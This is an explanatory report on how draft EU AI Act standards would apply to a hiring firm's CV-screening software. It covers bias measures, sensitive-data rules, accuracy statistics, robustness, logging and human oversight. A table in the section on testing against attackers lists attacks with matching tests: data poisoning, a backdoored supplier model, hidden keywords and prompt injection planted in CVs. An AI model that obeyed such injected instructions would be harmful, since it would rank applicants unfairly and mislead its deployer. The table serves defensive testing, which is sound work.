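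In dynamic testing, the tester runs the model and then the whole system, including the screen that recruiters see. A fair model can still produce unfair results if the screen shows only twenty names and recruiters never scroll down. The tester also tries extreme inputs for each group, such as a CV with forty years of work experience.

If the tests reveal bias, the organisation can change the data, the training or the use of the model's scores. It could collect more applications from group B or give the existing ones more weight. It could train the model to reduce both its errors and the gap between groups. It could also change the passing score.

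Another listed technique is to use a different classifier for each group. In hiring, scoring people differently because of their ethnic origin could itself be unlawful discrimination. According to the document's introduction, the techniques are "agnostic of context", so the firm has to check whether each one is legal for its purpose.

After release, the organisation monitors the system and repeats the tests when its own criteria for retesting are met. The draft's reasons for reassessment include new users, changed relationships in the data and changing social norms.

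prEN 18283, the European draft on bias, is the document that will matter most for the AI Act. According to Davenport's list, it covers topics in much the same order, from examples of bias through management and assessment to methods for reducing bias in data and annotations. It also covers bias that comes from an algorithm's design. Trade unions proposed more guidance on mitigation after a working draft circulated in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

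The scope of the draft in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), an entry for an English edition dated November 2026, has the same wording. Read alone, this wording would let a firm that specified nothing about older applicants claim it had no unwanted bias against them. The full phrase begins with "includes" and ends with "in the context of the AI Act", so a provider could not safely rely on that reading. The final text should still rule it out.

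### Equal errors and unequal shortlists

The hiring firm's software, before any human review, passes 94% of qualified applicants and 5% of unqualified ones. Suppose these rates are the same in both groups. The client's 10,000 applications then produce the following result:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 1,400 | 600 |
| Qualified applicants who pass (94%) | 1,316 | 564 |
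| Unqualified applicants who pass (5%) | 230 | 170 |
| All who pass | 1,546 (25.8%) | 734 (18.4%) |

Equalised odds is a measure of fairness that requires equal error rates across groups. Qualified people must have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to, and the same applies to unqualified people. The software satisfies this measure exactly.

Another measure is equal selection rates, or demographic parity, which the second auditor used in the first hiring example. The software fails this test because group B's selection rate is 0.71 times group A's. The four-fifths rule, a long-standing US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may be discriminatory.

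The measures conflict because a group's selection rate depends on the share of its members who are qualified. If that share is q, the selection rate is 0.94q + 0.05(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.05 + 0.89q. Since q is 23.3% in group A and 15% in group B, the selection rates have to differ. With equal error rates, they could match only if the groups had the same share of qualified people, or if the software passed qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless.

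Greater accuracy would make the ratio worse. The perfect shortlist in the first hiring example has a ratio of only 0.64.

To reach 0.8, the firm would have to pass 91 more people from group B or 170 fewer from group A. Only 36 qualified people in group B were rejected, so at least 55 of the 91 would be unqualified. Even if all 170 people removed from group A were unqualified, the error rates would no longer be equal, because 1.3% of unqualified applicants in group A would pass, compared with 5% in group B.

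Equal error rates depend on the label "qualified", so this example supports using them only if the labels are right. Suppose past recruiters undervalued foreign degrees, and 100 people in group B whom the data label unqualified could in fact do the job. The software passes only five of them. Its true pass rate for qualified people in group B is therefore 569 out of 700, or 81%, but the firm would still calculate 94% from its records. Selection rates do not depend on the label, so a low ratio between the groups' rates can prompt someone to check the labels.

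### Whether the drafts choose a measure

TS 12791 leaves the choice of metrics, including between these two measures, to the organisation, which must document its reasons. It requires the organisation to compare how often the system is correct for each group, and its example of a criterion is a limit on false positives or false negatives. Both provisions favour error rates, but it also mentions raising the ratio of selection rates as a possible training objective. For the metrics themselves, it refers to ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a Technical Report, which cannot contain requirements.

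The published scope of prEN 18283 does not name a governing measure either. In Davenport's June 2025 outline, the clause on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed". The firm could currently report equal error rates, leave out the 0.71 and explain its choice in writing. The final draft of TS 12791 partly addresses this by listing the use of several metrics, broken down by group, as a way to "avoid gaming".

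*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to govern bias in job matching. The paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show whether the design reduces bias.

The design's first stage turns what candidates say, for instance to a chatbot, into a list of skills. An audit compares how often past data assign each skill to different groups. A counterfactual test then swaps gendered words in an interview transcript and checks whether the extracted skills change. If "cleaning" disappears from the profile when "she" becomes "he", the model has learned a stereotype. Another test inserts stereotyped phrases into neutral transcripts. Serious faults, such as clearly misrepresenting someone, block a profile until it is corrected, while smaller ones are logged.

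In the second stage, separate software agents rank the matches on behalf of the candidate, the company and a regulator, and a voting rule combines the three rankings. If the result crosses a fairness threshold, the system tries other settings before it releases a recommendation.

The first stage would help the hiring firm because it checks for bias before candidates are ranked. A model that fails to recognise a skill in group B's CVs gives even a fair ranking method wrong information. The second stage shows where interests conflict, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds, the voting rule and the weight of each agent. Forster and colleagues state that their framework is neutral between definitions of fairness, so the firm could not use it to decide whether 0.71 is acceptable.

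### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To calculate either measure, the firm must know each person's group. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the firm can compare women with men under the ordinary rules. It needs special permission if groups A and B differ in ethnic origin.

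The final draft of TS 12791 gives the example of a developer who trains a credit-rating system without gender data but keeps that data separately so that testers can look for bias. A model trained without a sensitive field can still use a proxy for it, and testers need the field to measure the effect.

The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Union explains in the amendment's recitals that deployers can also cause bias, as can systems that are not high-risk. The permission does not oblige the newly covered organisations to test for bias.

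The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test, National Law Review reports. Parliament and the Council restored that test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The permission already applies, so the firm does not have to wait until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

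Anyone who uses it must meet several conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access
- no other party receives or can access the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
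- its records explain why it needed the data

"Strictly necessary" is hard to apply because precise estimates need large samples, while data protection law favors collecting less data. Suppose the client asks only 400 applicants about their ethnic origin, in the same proportions as before, and finds a ratio of 0.71. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.48 to 1.05, so the client would have exposed 400 people's information without being able to tell whether the software selects the groups equally. With all 10,000 applicants, the interval would be about 0.66 to 0.77, which is entirely below 0.8.

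The ban on sharing creates another difficulty because the client has the applicants and the firm has the model. Before the amendment, the special permission did not cover the client. Now the client can run the test itself and send the firm only the totals, such as 734 passes out of 4,000. The firm would learn that there is a gap but could not study the individual cases behind it. The ban also seems to stop an outside auditor from seeing the raw data, and once the data is deleted, nobody can repeat the calculation.

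These conditions are still worth having, because a leaked list linking job applicants to their religion or health could do more damage than a biased ranking. But the conditions favour a single careful test over regular monitoring, and bias can appear long after release. The firm should at least keep the totals, the method and the code so that an inspector can follow what it did.

The standards will probably offer little help with this. In June 2025 the working group was not drafting anything on the permission. Davenport said this was because it is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked both earlier examples and specific knowledge. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise the phrase "strictly necessary".

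### Who may decide what counts as discrimination

The objection that private experts are making public choices applies especially to bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, report a dilemma that other commentators have described. A standards body can make these choices itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among groups with opposing interests, which may be impossible. The resulting standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many uses of AI.

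Davis and Schmidt also give reasons for delegating these questions to standards bodies, which can act faster than lawmakers. European drafters have an easier task than international ones, because they have EU fundamental rights as a guide and do not need worldwide agreement. Davis and Schmidt concede that it is easier to criticise lawmakers for delegating these questions than to find an alternative within the Act.

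The committee cannot change the law on discrimination, which weakens the criticism. Article 10 refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law". Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An applicant could use the ratio of 0.71 to help show the disadvantage, and the firm could use the equal error rates to help justify the practice. A court would then ask whether the firm could have selected people in a less harmful way, which no single metric can show. A presumption of conformity with the AI Act would not prevent the applicant from suing.

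But few rejected applicants know enough to sue, and most firms will do only what the standard requires. If prEN 18283 treated equal error rates as sufficient, the 0.71 might never be discovered.

Standards experts are well placed to specify how to calculate a ratio, how large a sample must be and what to record, but they have no special authority to decide how unequal a shortlist may be. They could stay within their competence by requiring providers to report both error rates and selection rates for each group, with the uncertainty of each figure. That would give courts and authorities the evidence they need and prevent firms from reporting only the measure they pass.

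## Testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Reporting error rates for each group helps only if the test that produced them was sound. Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

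In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct. The term is broader in Article 15. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's request for standards, which defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The hiring firm's software is designed to find qualified applicants, and the share of correct predictions is only one measure of how well it does that.

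Robustness means that performance stays stable when conditions worsen, for example when an applicant uploads a blurred scan. The draft standard prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, May 2026) describes cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

Researchers call a system's resistance to inputs manipulated by an attacker "adversarial robustness", while the EU AI Act treats such attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. For a tester, the label mainly determines which standard to consult. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the legal and technical vocabularies.

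### Choosing a measure of accuracy

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in any evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what result to accept. Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could be right almost every time while missing every case.

The hiring firm faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose it can choose between its current software and a second version with a higher passing score. The client's 10,000 applicants include 2,000 qualified people.

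| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 1,880 | 1,700 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 120 | 300 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 400 | 80 |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are correct) | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Precision (share of those who pass who are qualified) | 82.5% | 95.5% |
| Recall (share of the qualified who pass) | 94% | 85% |
| F1 (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)) | 0.88 | 0.90 |

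Version 2 has better accuracy, precision and F1, but it rejects an additional 180 qualified people. A firm that reported only accuracy could truthfully call Version 2 an improvement.

The firm could instead decide that rejecting a qualified person is U times as bad as passing an unqualified one. Version 1 rejects 180 fewer qualified people but passes 320 more unqualified ones, so it does less harm if U is above about 1.8. The client, whose recruiters have to interview everyone who passes, may want a lower U than the applicants would. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that using such a factor assumes the harms are comparable, and give the example of weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

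The Act requires providers to name their metrics in the technical documentation, justify them, and give the expected accuracy overall and for the groups on which they intend the system to be used. Neither the Act nor the existing standards prescribe a metric for each use. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a Technical Report on testing AI-based software, calls for a justification based on the model's risks. The firm could probably justify either F1, because it balances two kinds of error, or recall, because it protects applicants.

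Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect harmonised standards to focus on procedure and leave such choices to providers, because uses of AI vary so much and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. They are probably right about these limits, but a standard could still require providers to report, for each group, the four counts behind all these metrics, so that anyone could calculate the metrics a provider left out. For version 1, the counts are 1,880 qualified people who pass, 120 qualified people who fail, 400 unqualified people who pass and 7,600 unqualified people who fail.

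A provider can base the result it will accept on how well people do the job now, but it still has to choose between the average recruiter and the best one. The acceptable result also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that melanoma software should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but that a lower level of performance may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The same reasoning would allow a lower level for hiring software that only sorts applications.

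Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. A shared benchmark would make products easier to compare, but the highest-scoring product may still not perform well enough for a particular job.

### How many people a test needs

The firm's limit for wrong rejections was 3%, and a trial with human review produced a rate of 2%. Whether that result shows that the firm meets its limit depends on the size of the trial. If the trial covered n qualified applicants and measured a rate of p, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

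p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the firm repeated the trial many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

With 10 wrong rejections among 500 qualified applicants, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%. The true rate could therefore be above the firm's 3% limit. With 20 wrong rejections among 1,000, the measured rate is still 2%, but the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, so the larger trial is enough to show, by this formula, that the firm meets its limit.

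But the margin is small, and the formula is unreliable for rare events. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, is 1.3% to 3.1% for the same 20 errors in 1,000, which includes the limit. With 24 errors in 1,200, both methods give an upper end below 3%. A standard that required an interval would also have to specify the method, because otherwise a provider could try several and report the one that passed.

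The sample also has to grow quickly as the result approaches the limit. Rearranging the first formula gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

where d is the distance between the measured rate and the limit. A measured rate of 2% needs about 750 qualified applicants, but a rate of 2.5% needs about 3,750.

Results for individual groups are even less certain. If 300 of the 1,000 qualified applicants belong to group B and 6 of them are wrongly rejected, the rate is again 2%, but the interval runs from 0.4% to 3.6%. Testing 1,000 qualified people from group B would require every application the client receives from such people over twenty months.

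Testers can easily overlook combinations of groups. A sample of 1,000 can include 500 women and 300 people from group B, as planned, but only 20 women from group B. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination against people in such a combination may then go unnoticed.

Testers often use bootstrapping for metrics such as F1, whose confidence intervals have no simple formula. A computer draws thousands of samples from the test set, putting each record back each time, and calculates the metric for each sample. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Bootstrapping cannot correct a test set that represents the wrong population, and the basic version does not account for errors that occur together, as they might if one tired recruiter reviewed 100 of the applications.

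The Act implies a need for such calculations but does not require them. Article 9 refers to "probabilistic thresholds" but does not specify how confident a provider must be of meeting them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the range of plausible results should fall on the acceptable side of a threshold, and no standard for the Act specifies this yet. The published scope of the new accuracy draft, prEN 18229-4 (CEN-CENELEC), covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and does not mention sample size or uncertainty. As of early December 2026, no published passage from the European drafts requires a confidence interval.

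The drafters could close this gap without making a political decision, because it is a statistical question whether 500 applicants are enough to show compliance with a 3% limit.

Small providers could object that they do not have 1,000 applicants whose qualifications they know. That is a reason to let them report a wide interval, perhaps with closer monitoring after release, but not to let them report 2% as if it were exact.

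### Evaluating systems that process images and text

Standards for particular tasks could be more precise. JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18281 on methods for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, and ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 23282 on the same for natural language processing. Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026. It also listed a draft of ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, which would suit the hiring firm's ranking better than the other two.

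A standard for a specific task can define what counts as a correct output. Suppose the firm's CV reader lists eight skills for an applicant whose CV contains ten, and six of the eight are right. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. To calculate these figures, a tester first needs a rule for near matches, such as "accounts" in the CV and "bookkeeping" in the output. Similarly, a tester of medical imaging software needs a rule for how closely the system's outline of a mole must match a dermatologist's to count as correct. If two laboratories use different rules, their results are not comparable.

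Rules for counting missed skills do not determine how many are tolerable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the vision and language documents are unlikely to give explicit guidance on the risks of particular uses. The hiring firm would have to test the whole system as well as the CV reader, because a correct list of skills can still lead to a bad ranking.

### Robustness of what, and to what

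An accuracy test uses the conditions the provider expects, and a robustness test changes them. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness has no usable meaning until the tester specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. The hiring firm might require recall to stay stable when CVs arrive as scans, use foreign date formats or contain unfamiliar job titles.

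Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. Both measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a healthy one. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the network with six methods at three strengths each. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays as well. A network could pass either test and fail the other, so a hospital considering a network described as "robust" should ask which changes the maker tested it against.

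The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to assess neural networks. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is only a Technical Report. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* catalogue describes it as "background about existing methods". According to Tamponi and colleagues, it distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods.

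A statistical test compares performance on altered inputs with performance on the originals. Suppose the firm's software passes 940 of 1,000 CVs from qualified applicants. When the firm runs scanned copies of the same CVs, 45 people who had passed now fail and 10 who had failed now pass, so the pass rate drops from 94% to 90.5%. Since each person appears in both runs, the tester can use the 55 changed decisions to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the drop, which is about 2.1 to 4.9 percentage points. If the firm had decided in advance to allow a drop of up to two points, its software fails the test because the whole interval is above that limit.

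The draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, provides a methodology for such statistical tests. According to the draft, these tests are useful because they let a tester explore a wide range of inputs and can reinforce any other kind of assessment.

Formal methods, the subject of the second part, use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input within stated bounds. For example, a simple scoring rule might give four points for each year of experience and ten for each relevant certificate, with a pass mark of 50. An applicant with nine years and two certificates scores 56. If the CV reader is never wrong by more than one year, the score stays between 52 and 60, so no such mistake can make this applicant fail. An applicant with eight years and two certificates scores 52, but a mistake could reduce that to 48,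 so the same guarantee cannot be proved for them.

A neural network makes far more calculations than this rule does. Many formal methods use approximate bounds that loosen at each step, so they may fail to prove a true claim. A proof also covers only the changes that somebody specified, so the one above would not help an applicant whose certificate the software overlooked.

Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The firm could ask experienced recruiters to submit awkward CVs and study the results. They may find problems that nobody thought to include in a statistical test, but another team might find different ones.

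The provider still chooses among these methods. The series also covers only neural networks, so it would not apply to hiring software built from decision trees. The Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors but are clear and prescriptive enough to guide each use. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for general standards to be that specific.

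They propose general standards for shared principles and separate documents listing the relevant disturbances for each field. For the hiring firm, a list of common faults in CVs would be more useful than another definition of robustness. An online repository would collect tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest new ones. Because providers have a reason to suggest tests that their own products pass, someone independent would have to select the entries. Using an entry would not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

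### Testing against attackers

Random tests often miss the inputs an attacker looks for. If one in a million altered CVs fools the software, a test of 10,000 random alterations has only a 1% chance of including one, but an attacker can search for one deliberately.

CEN-CENELEC sent prEN 18282 out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, and a catalogue lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. A provider first describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection, such as its model and data. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the work.

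The draft groups its measures by threat. For each of the five main threats, it covers ways to prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it and control its consequences. A separate clause deals with generative models. The hiring firm could turn these threats into tests as follows:

| Threat | What it could mean in hiring | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds false records of successful applicants to the training data | Add known false records to a copy, retrain the model and compare the rankings |
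| Model poisoning | A language model from a supplier contains a hidden trigger | Compare its answers with those of a trusted model on suspicious phrases |
| Model evasion | An applicant hides keywords in white text | Add hidden keywords to unqualified applicants' CVs and count how many pass |
| Confidentiality attack | An outsider finds out whether a person's application was in the training data | Try to identify known training records and compare the success rate with guessing |
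| Model flaws | A malformed date produces a very high score | Submit damaged and extreme inputs |
| Indirect prompt injection, a threat to generative models | A CV contains an instruction to rank its author first | Insert such instructions into CVs and check whether the ranking changes |

The draft also has a subclause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. An applicant attacking CV-screening software can only submit CVs and see the results, while a former employee may have a copy of the model. Tests that imitate an applicant's attack therefore provide little evidence of how well the software would withstand one by a former employee.

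Suppose testers add hidden keywords to the CVs of 190 unqualified people whom the software had rejected, and 50 now pass, an attack success rate of 26%. This rate is closer to a minimum than an average, because a more skilled attacker might find wording that works more often. The confidence interval from the earlier example would describe the variation between CVs but not between attackers.

According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. Its subclause on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, compared with about twelve pages on measures. That leaves little room for numerical limits, so providers will probably have to set their own.

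One of the draft's principles also lets providers use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify it in the technical documentation. This makes sense because attackers change their methods faster than committees revise standards. But a provider might call a test unattainable merely because it is expensive, and the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards rules out arbitrary choices. The final text should explain what makes a technique unattainable.

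The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk is also a little narrow. It covers loss or disruption caused by an incident, and a note mentions harm to an organisation. If an unqualified applicant uses hidden keywords to get onto a shortlist, a qualified person loses an interview, even though the firm may lose nothing. The introduction does recognise harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the drafters evidently did not mean to exclude harm to that person.

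### Why accuracy and robustness became separate drafts

JTC 21 has published far less about its work on accuracy and robustness than about cybersecurity. In May 2025, CEN-CENELEC began a draft covering both accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Serbia's national standards body, ISS, records that a comment period on the draft closed on 6 January 2026.

The committee then rearranged the series. Part 1 had originally combined logging, transparency and human oversight, as an earlier ISS entry shows. In March 2026, ISS recorded a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By the end of May, CEN-CENELEC had limited Part 3 to human oversight. Transparency became Part 2, the number previously used for the draft on accuracy and robustness. That draft had disappeared from Portail Qualité's list by July. On 4 August, CEN-CENELEC started two new projects, prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and prEN 18229-5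 on robustness.

There is no public explanation for the split. Slides from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 in 2024 show that the Commission had asked for the two subjects separately, with accuracy as the sixth item of its request and robustness as the seventh. But that list already existed when the committee began the joint draft, so it does not explain why the committee later split them.

A more likely reason is that some subjects were ready before others. CEN-CENELEC sent the logging part out for enquiry on 28 May, which would have been harder if logging had still shared a document with unfinished subjects. Accuracy and robustness may have needed more time. When the European Commission set a new deadline for the standards in 2025, it called the matters they had to address "technically complex and novel".

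Some references to prEN 18229-2 are misleading because the number was reused. DIN's catalogue still lists the draft as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also refers readers to prEN 18229-2 in its non-binding guide to robustness, published for use until the standards arrive. A provider who orders the draft to learn about robustness testing may therefore receive a document about transparency.

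Separate drafts can advance at different speeds, which could help the hiring firm if the accuracy draft is finished first. But the two subjects depend on each other, because a robustness test measures how far performance falls from a baseline. If the drafts let a provider measure accuracy with recall and robustness with F1, an improvement in precision could hide a loss of qualified applicants. The drafters should require the same metrics in both tests.

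The projects have only about seven months from their start to the mid-March 2027 deadline for closing an enquiry, a date estimated from the progress of EN 18286. The joint draft had already gone more than fourteen months without a recorded enquiry. The experts can presumably reuse much of its text, and ETUC reported in December 2025 that the committee planned strict time limits for dealing with comments. The hiring firm should still prepare its own test plan and write down the metrics, sample sizes and assumptions about attackers before it sees any results.

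## Logging, transparency and human oversight in use

A test plan covers the hiring software only up to its release. After that, the software ranks people who were not in the test set, for recruiters the firm may never meet. The provider has to prepare for this by building in logs (Article 12 of the AI Act), writing instructions (Article 13) and giving people a way to step in (Article 14).

### Which events belong in the log

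Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrotechnical association, the logs help detect risks and significant changes, support the provider's monitoring after release and help deployers monitor the system in operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as hiring software, have to work out for themselves which events to record.

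Two drafts help with that. The international ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to build a logging system, and the European prEN 18229-1 links that work to the Act. Smith (2026) calls this division of labour deliberate in *Two standards, one architecture*, an article in the adamleonsmith newsletter. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for hiring software begin. Part of prEN 18229-1's content comes from ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and the risk management draft, so a firm needs all four documents to follow it.

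Under ISO/IEC 24970, the provider chooses events according to risk and justifies its criteria in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's edition of the draft sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups:

| Group | Triggers in the draft | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes | The software cannot open a CV |
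| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended domain, model drift | Group B's selection rate drops sharply |
| Human oversight | Actions by the people in control | A recruiter overrules a rejection |

In prEN 18229-1, a note to the definition of an event includes expected changes that do not occur. This is useful for recording missed reviews. In the earlier risk example, wrong rejections rose from 2% to 4% because recruiters skipped half of the borderline cases. Ordinary software records clicks, so it does not log a skipped review unless someone has designed an entry for it.

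A log entry under ISO/IEC 24970 can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. VDE's summary of the information the draft requires is mostly about errors, including their codes, messages and severity, and how the system recovered. This information documents a crash better than an unfair ranking, because software that wrongly rejects a nurse has usually run as designed and produces no error message.

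The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to providers as well as deployers. prEN 18229-1 would set a stricter rule for irreversible harm, requiring logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This matters in hiring because a rejected applicant can rarely get the job later, and a pattern of bias may be visible only across a full year of applications.

Storage costs don't justify deleting logs early. If each application produced two kilobytes of log data, the client's 10,000 applications would fill only 20 megabytes a year. The main obstacle to keeping logs is data protection law, which limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. The client could remove the details that identify people and keep the rest, but then it could no longer look up what happened to a particular applicant.

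### One rejected applicant in the log

The following entry is invented, but its structure follows ISO/IEC 24970. It concerns the nurse from the risk example, who spent three years caring for a parent, and assumes that the software now sends borderline cases to a recruiter.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Entry and event code | 58213, human review completed |
| Time | 2028-03-14T16:42:21+01:00 |
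| Source | Ranking model 4.2.1, CV reader 2.7 |
| Application | A-40817, for job J-112 |
| Input | Digital fingerprint of the CV file; 11 years' experience; 36-month career break |
| Output | Score 0.47; pass mark 0.50; sent to human review |
| Reviewer | R-17 |
| Review | Opened 16:42:10; rejection confirmed 16:42:21; no reason given |
| Linked entries | 58190 (application received), 58197 (score calculated) |
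| Severity | Information |

An investigator could establish that version 4.2.1 produced the score, that the nurse just missed the pass mark, and that the software sent the case to a recruiter as intended. The recruiter confirmed the rejection 11 seconds after opening the case. These facts would largely satisfy the draft's idea of traceability, in which an authority or provider can verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

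The nurse would want to know the reason for the rejection, but the entry does not give it. The entry records a career break and a low score, but not whether the break lowered the score. To find out, the firm could run the same CV through version 4.2.1 again, once as submitted and once without the break. If removing the break raised the score from 0.47 to 0.58, the firm would know that the break had lowered it.

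That experiment requires the original CV, the old model and its settings. The fingerprint in the log can only confirm that a CV someone produces later is the same file. If the CV reader used a language model that another company has since withdrawn, the firm may be unable to repeat the calculation.

The entry also doesn't show whether the nurse was qualified or whether the recruiter read the CV. Eleven seconds suggests a glance, although the recruiter could have read a printed copy earlier. Discrimination against a group would show only across many entries, and this log omits group membership to protect privacy.

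Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This log would help the firm explain the system's role but little about the main elements of the decision. The firm could easily improve the log by making recruiters enter a reason before they confirm a borderline rejection.

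### What the client needs to know

The client depends on the provider's instructions for use to interpret a score of 0.47. Article 13 lists what they must contain:

| Required information | What the hiring firm could write |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Where to report a fault |
| Intended purpose | The kinds of job for which the software may rank applicants |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could reduce them | The software passes 94% of qualified applicants, but 90.5% when CVs are scans |
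| Foreseeable risks, including from misuse | Recruiters may read only the top twenty names |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Error rates and selection rates for groups A and B |
| Input requirements and relevant facts about the data sets, when appropriate | Accepted languages, and which clients supplied past applications |
| Help with explaining and interpreting outputs, where applicable | A score of 0.47 does not mean a 47% chance of being qualified |
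| Changes planned in advance | Yearly retraining |
| Human oversight measures | Who should review borderline cases, and how |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | The schedule for updates |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | How to export the log and set its retention period |

CEN-CENELEC's draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is meant to give providers in every sector terminology, requirements and guidance. A firm can write most of its instructions from Article 13 without waiting for the standard. A standard would help most by clarifying the article's phrase "when appropriate", which could let a provider leave out poor results for one group.

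The instructions should also state how much time oversight will take. If the client has 600 borderline applications a year and each takes five minutes to review properly, a recruiter will need 50 hours a year to review them. If the client learns this only after buying the software, its recruiters will probably end up spending 11 seconds on each application.

### What oversight requires of screens and staff

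Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias.

The draft standard for this article is prEN 18229-3. CEN-CENELEC's entry in the German catalogue lists the German edition as published on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. According to the draft's contents list, a provider starts from its risk scenarios, considers how quickly someone would have to react, and then selects oversight measures from three categories: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously.

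For the hiring firm, a quarterly check of rejected applications would be an after-the-fact review, and sending borderline cases to a recruiter would be similar to an alert. Continuous monitoring is better suited to a machine that can injure someone within seconds than to a list that recruiters read the next morning.

The draft has a subclause for each way of intervening. On the recruiter's screen, they could look like this:

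| Function | What the recruiter could do |
|---|---|
| Disregard | Hide the scores and read the applications in order of arrival |
| Override | Change a proposed rejection to an interview |
| Reverse | Reopen an application after the software has sent a rejection |
| Move to a safe state | Stop all automatic rejections and hold the applications for review |

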